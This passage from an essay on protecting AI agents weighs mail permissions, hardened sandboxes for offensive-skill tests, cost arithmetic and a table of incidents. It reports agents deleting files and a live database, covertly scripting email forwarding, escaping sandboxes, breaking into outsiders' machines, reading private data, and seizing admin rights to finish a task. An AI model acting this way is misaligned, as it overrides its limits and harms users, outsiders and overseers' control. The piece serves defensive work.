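But the user can judge whether a contract should go to an unfamiliar address. The assistant should therefore write drafts, and a person should approve the recipient and attachments of anything that leaves the company. Its mail token should let it read and draft messages but not set forwarding rules, since one rule could copy every later message to an outsider. It should run commands in a virtual machine or on a remote server with only the necessary folders mounted, and it should not be able to delete anything in those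 folders unless the work requires it. Cowork follows much of this pattern for files, but a connector to a mail service reaches beyond the virtual machine and needs its own limits.

Prompt injection is only one concern. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an agent, after a context reset, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but wasn't sure. An agent without permission to send mail or change forwarding settings couldn't have used the mail service to carry out the plan.

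### A frontier model under test for hacking

For a test of offensive skill, the answers to nearly every question are unfavourable. The systems at risk belong to outsiders who never agreed to take part. The model is as capable as its developer can make it, its usual safeguards are off, and it may run thousands of times on tasks that reward getting around obstacles.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that before its incidents the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

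- Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Let the model attack the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It begins by studying the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
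- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves the scope.

The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no connection. If the model finds out that the claim is false, it has a reason to doubt that anything it sees is real.

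Even a clear instruction can only supplement network controls. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The network controls therefore have to work without the model's cooperation. OpenAI's use of two independent sets of them is justified here, though it would be excessive for the other three deployments.

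### Weighing mistakes against escapes

Even a calculation with invented numbers can show which of these answers matter most. Suppose a laptop agent runs 2,000 sessions a year, or about eight per working day. At the average of 20 hours a week that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users, each session would last about half an hour. If 1 session in 1,000 includes a damaging mistake that costs $500, the agent makes two such mistakes a year, costing $1,000 in total. File rules that stop 95% of the damage would save $950 a year and leave $50 in losses.

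Suppose the agent escapes through the kernel in 1 session out of 1,000,000. The expected number of escapes is then 0.002 a year, so an escape costing L dollars adds 0.002 × L to the yearly loss. This exceeds the remaining $50 only if L is above $25,000. Stronger isolation would be worth more than the file rules only if 0.002 × L exceeded $950, which means an escape would have to cost more than $475,000.

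| Invented case | Mistake losses left per year | Escapes per year | An escape matters more if it costs over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $50 | 0.002 | $25,000 |
| Agent 100 times as likely to escape | $50 | 0.2 | $250 |
| Mistakes ten times rarer | $5 | 0.002 | $2,500 |
| File rules stop only 29% of the damage | $710 | 0.002 | $355,000 |
| 20,000 sessions a year | $500 | 0.02 | $25,000 |

A more able agent is the change that most easily makes escapes a larger concern than ordinary mistakes, because it may escape more often while making fewer mistakes. With both changes from the table, escapes would be the larger concern if each one cost more than $25. The loss per escape matters just as much. If the laptop holds cloud keys worth $1 million to a thief, the expected loss from escapes in the base case is $2,000 a year, and moving the keys elsewhere would reduce it at almost no cost.

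The 29% comes from the earlier comparison of jai's default mode with public reports of file damage. It counts cases rather than dollars, so it's only a rough substitute, but it shows how much the base case depends on an optimistic 95%. If most of the damage happens inside the project, the developer should spend her next hour on snapshots before considering a virtual machine.

The number of sessions doesn't affect the threshold, because it multiplies both kinds of loss equally, but it does matter when a protection has a fixed cost. Suppose a virtual machine takes $400 of the developer's time each year and stops every escape, and each escape would cost $100,000. At 2,000 sessions a year, the machine prevents an expected loss of $200, which is less than it costs. At 4,000 it breaks even, and at 20,000 it prevents $2,000. At 2,000 sessions a year per laptop, a single developer would expect one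 escape in 500 years, while a company with 2,000 laptops would expect four a year, though real escapes would probably cluster.

Most of the inputs are unknown. The developer can count her own sessions, and researchers have timed the overhead of several sandboxes. But nobody appears to have measured how often agents make damaging mistakes in everyday use, how much damage those mistakes do on average, or what share of that damage is prevented by file rules. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents escape through a kernel or how much damage an escape does, either.

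For an agent trying to finish a job, the escape rate is roughly the share of sessions blocked by a boundary, times the chance that the agent tries to cross it, times the chance that it succeeds. The simulated tests supply only the second number, which is 15% for Opus 5. With that figure, if a boundary blocked 1 session in 1,000 and 1 attempt in 150 succeeded, there would be one escape per million sessions. But the blocking and success rates in this example are invented, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in real use.

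Raftari proposes a fuller formula, which multiplies the probability that an agent crosses a boundary by the impact and by the time until someone contains the agent. He also breaks the probability into factors such as the pressure to finish the task and the agents' ability to share discoveries. The result is rightly lower when an agent is stopped quickly, but the formula's weights still need to be estimated by experiment. Until then, the calculation is better for finding the input that would change a decision than for producing a budget figure.

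### Which measures would have helped

Another way to judge the protections is to check them against the incidents of 2025 and 2026, as the table below does. File rules limit what the agent can read, change and delete on a disk. Scoped access limits the agent's credentials and the operations they permit. Stronger isolation means a separate kernel, with the same folders and network as before. "No network" means no route out, direct or indirect, except to the model. Each entry assumes the measure worked as intended, and "unclear" means the public record doesn't settle the matter.

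| Incident | File rules | Scoped access | Stronger isolation | No network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and GPT-5.6 delete home directories | Prevented | No effect | Prevented if only the project was mounted | No effect |
| Cowork deletes family photos | Prevented only by a ban on deletion | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | No effect | Prevented | No effect | Unclear |
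| Cowork uploads private files (demonstration) | Reduced | Prevented by a check on the receiving account | No effect | No effect, because the upload went to the model's own service |
| Claude Code sends out cloud keys (exercise) | Prevented | Reduced | Prevented if the keys stayed outside | Prevented |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No effect | Unclear | Unclear | Prevented |
| OpenAI's agents take over a host machine | No effect | Reduced | Prevented by this route | Unclear |
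| Claude, Gemini and Meta's model reach outsiders from tests meant to be offline | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Prevented |
| AI Security Institute's agents attack real systems | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Prevented, but with a less realistic test |
| OpenAI's model questions an outside chatbot | No effect | Unclear | No effect | The measure that failed |

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to classify. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, before the break-in, but agents still set up a new message board and found another way out. Narrower credentials might have slowed the agents in May. Two agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but the way out was through the package service, which agents in a stronger virtual machine could still have contacted.

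The evidence is firmer for the tests that were mistakenly online. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The entry for Gemini and Meta's model rests on the companies' own brief accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model in the AI Security Institute's case did not escape its sandbox, so there was no escape for a stronger sandbox to prevent. The institute also found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

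Cutting the network looks best in the table mainly because so many of the published incidents come from hacking tests, which can often run offline. It would not have saved the home directories or the photos. Stronger isolation looks worse than it probably is, since an attack that a virtual machine stops rarely becomes a published incident. The entries for accidental deletions are the most reliable, because a mistaken command ends when the kernel blocks it, whereas agents like OpenAI's look for another route.

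### Signs that a choice no longer fits

A new tool is the easiest sign to notice. Cowork's virtual machine limits the agent to the folder the user mounted, but a connector added later may also give it access to a mailbox or a customer database. The answers to the questions about losses and channels then change, even though the sandbox is the same. Smaller changes can also add up. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it plans to have its own models attack its defences regularly to find such gaps.

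The operator should also repeat her tests and reconsider the protection whenever the model changes, because the simulated escape tests show that an upgrade can make an agent much more or much less likely to cross a boundary. She should do the same when she extends the time limit, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer.

The most urgent sign is a blocked task that the agent has no permitted way to abandon. In the January test that Anthropic at first overlooked, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by accidentally giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognized the problem and tried to abort, but a configuration mistake had disabled the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it explored its surroundings, broke into an outsider's machine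 and read one person's private information.

Less dramatic obstacles can have a similar effect. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time, which the site's interface offered no way to set. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for finishing. andreyex.ru reports that in the Trajectory Labs experiment, where the instructions forbade giving up, agents that lost direct access to the real site tried other network routes and outside services.

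Raftari recommends giving every agent an authorized way to end a task it can't finish, such as reporting the obstacle, asking for help or stopping. Anthropic has trained models on impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure, and it now thinks it was a mistake to leave these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training. The developer can check her own setup in a few minutes by asking the agent to fix a test that depends on a file it isn't allowed to read. She can then see whether the agent reports the problem, whether it looks for another way to read the file, and whether her stop command works.
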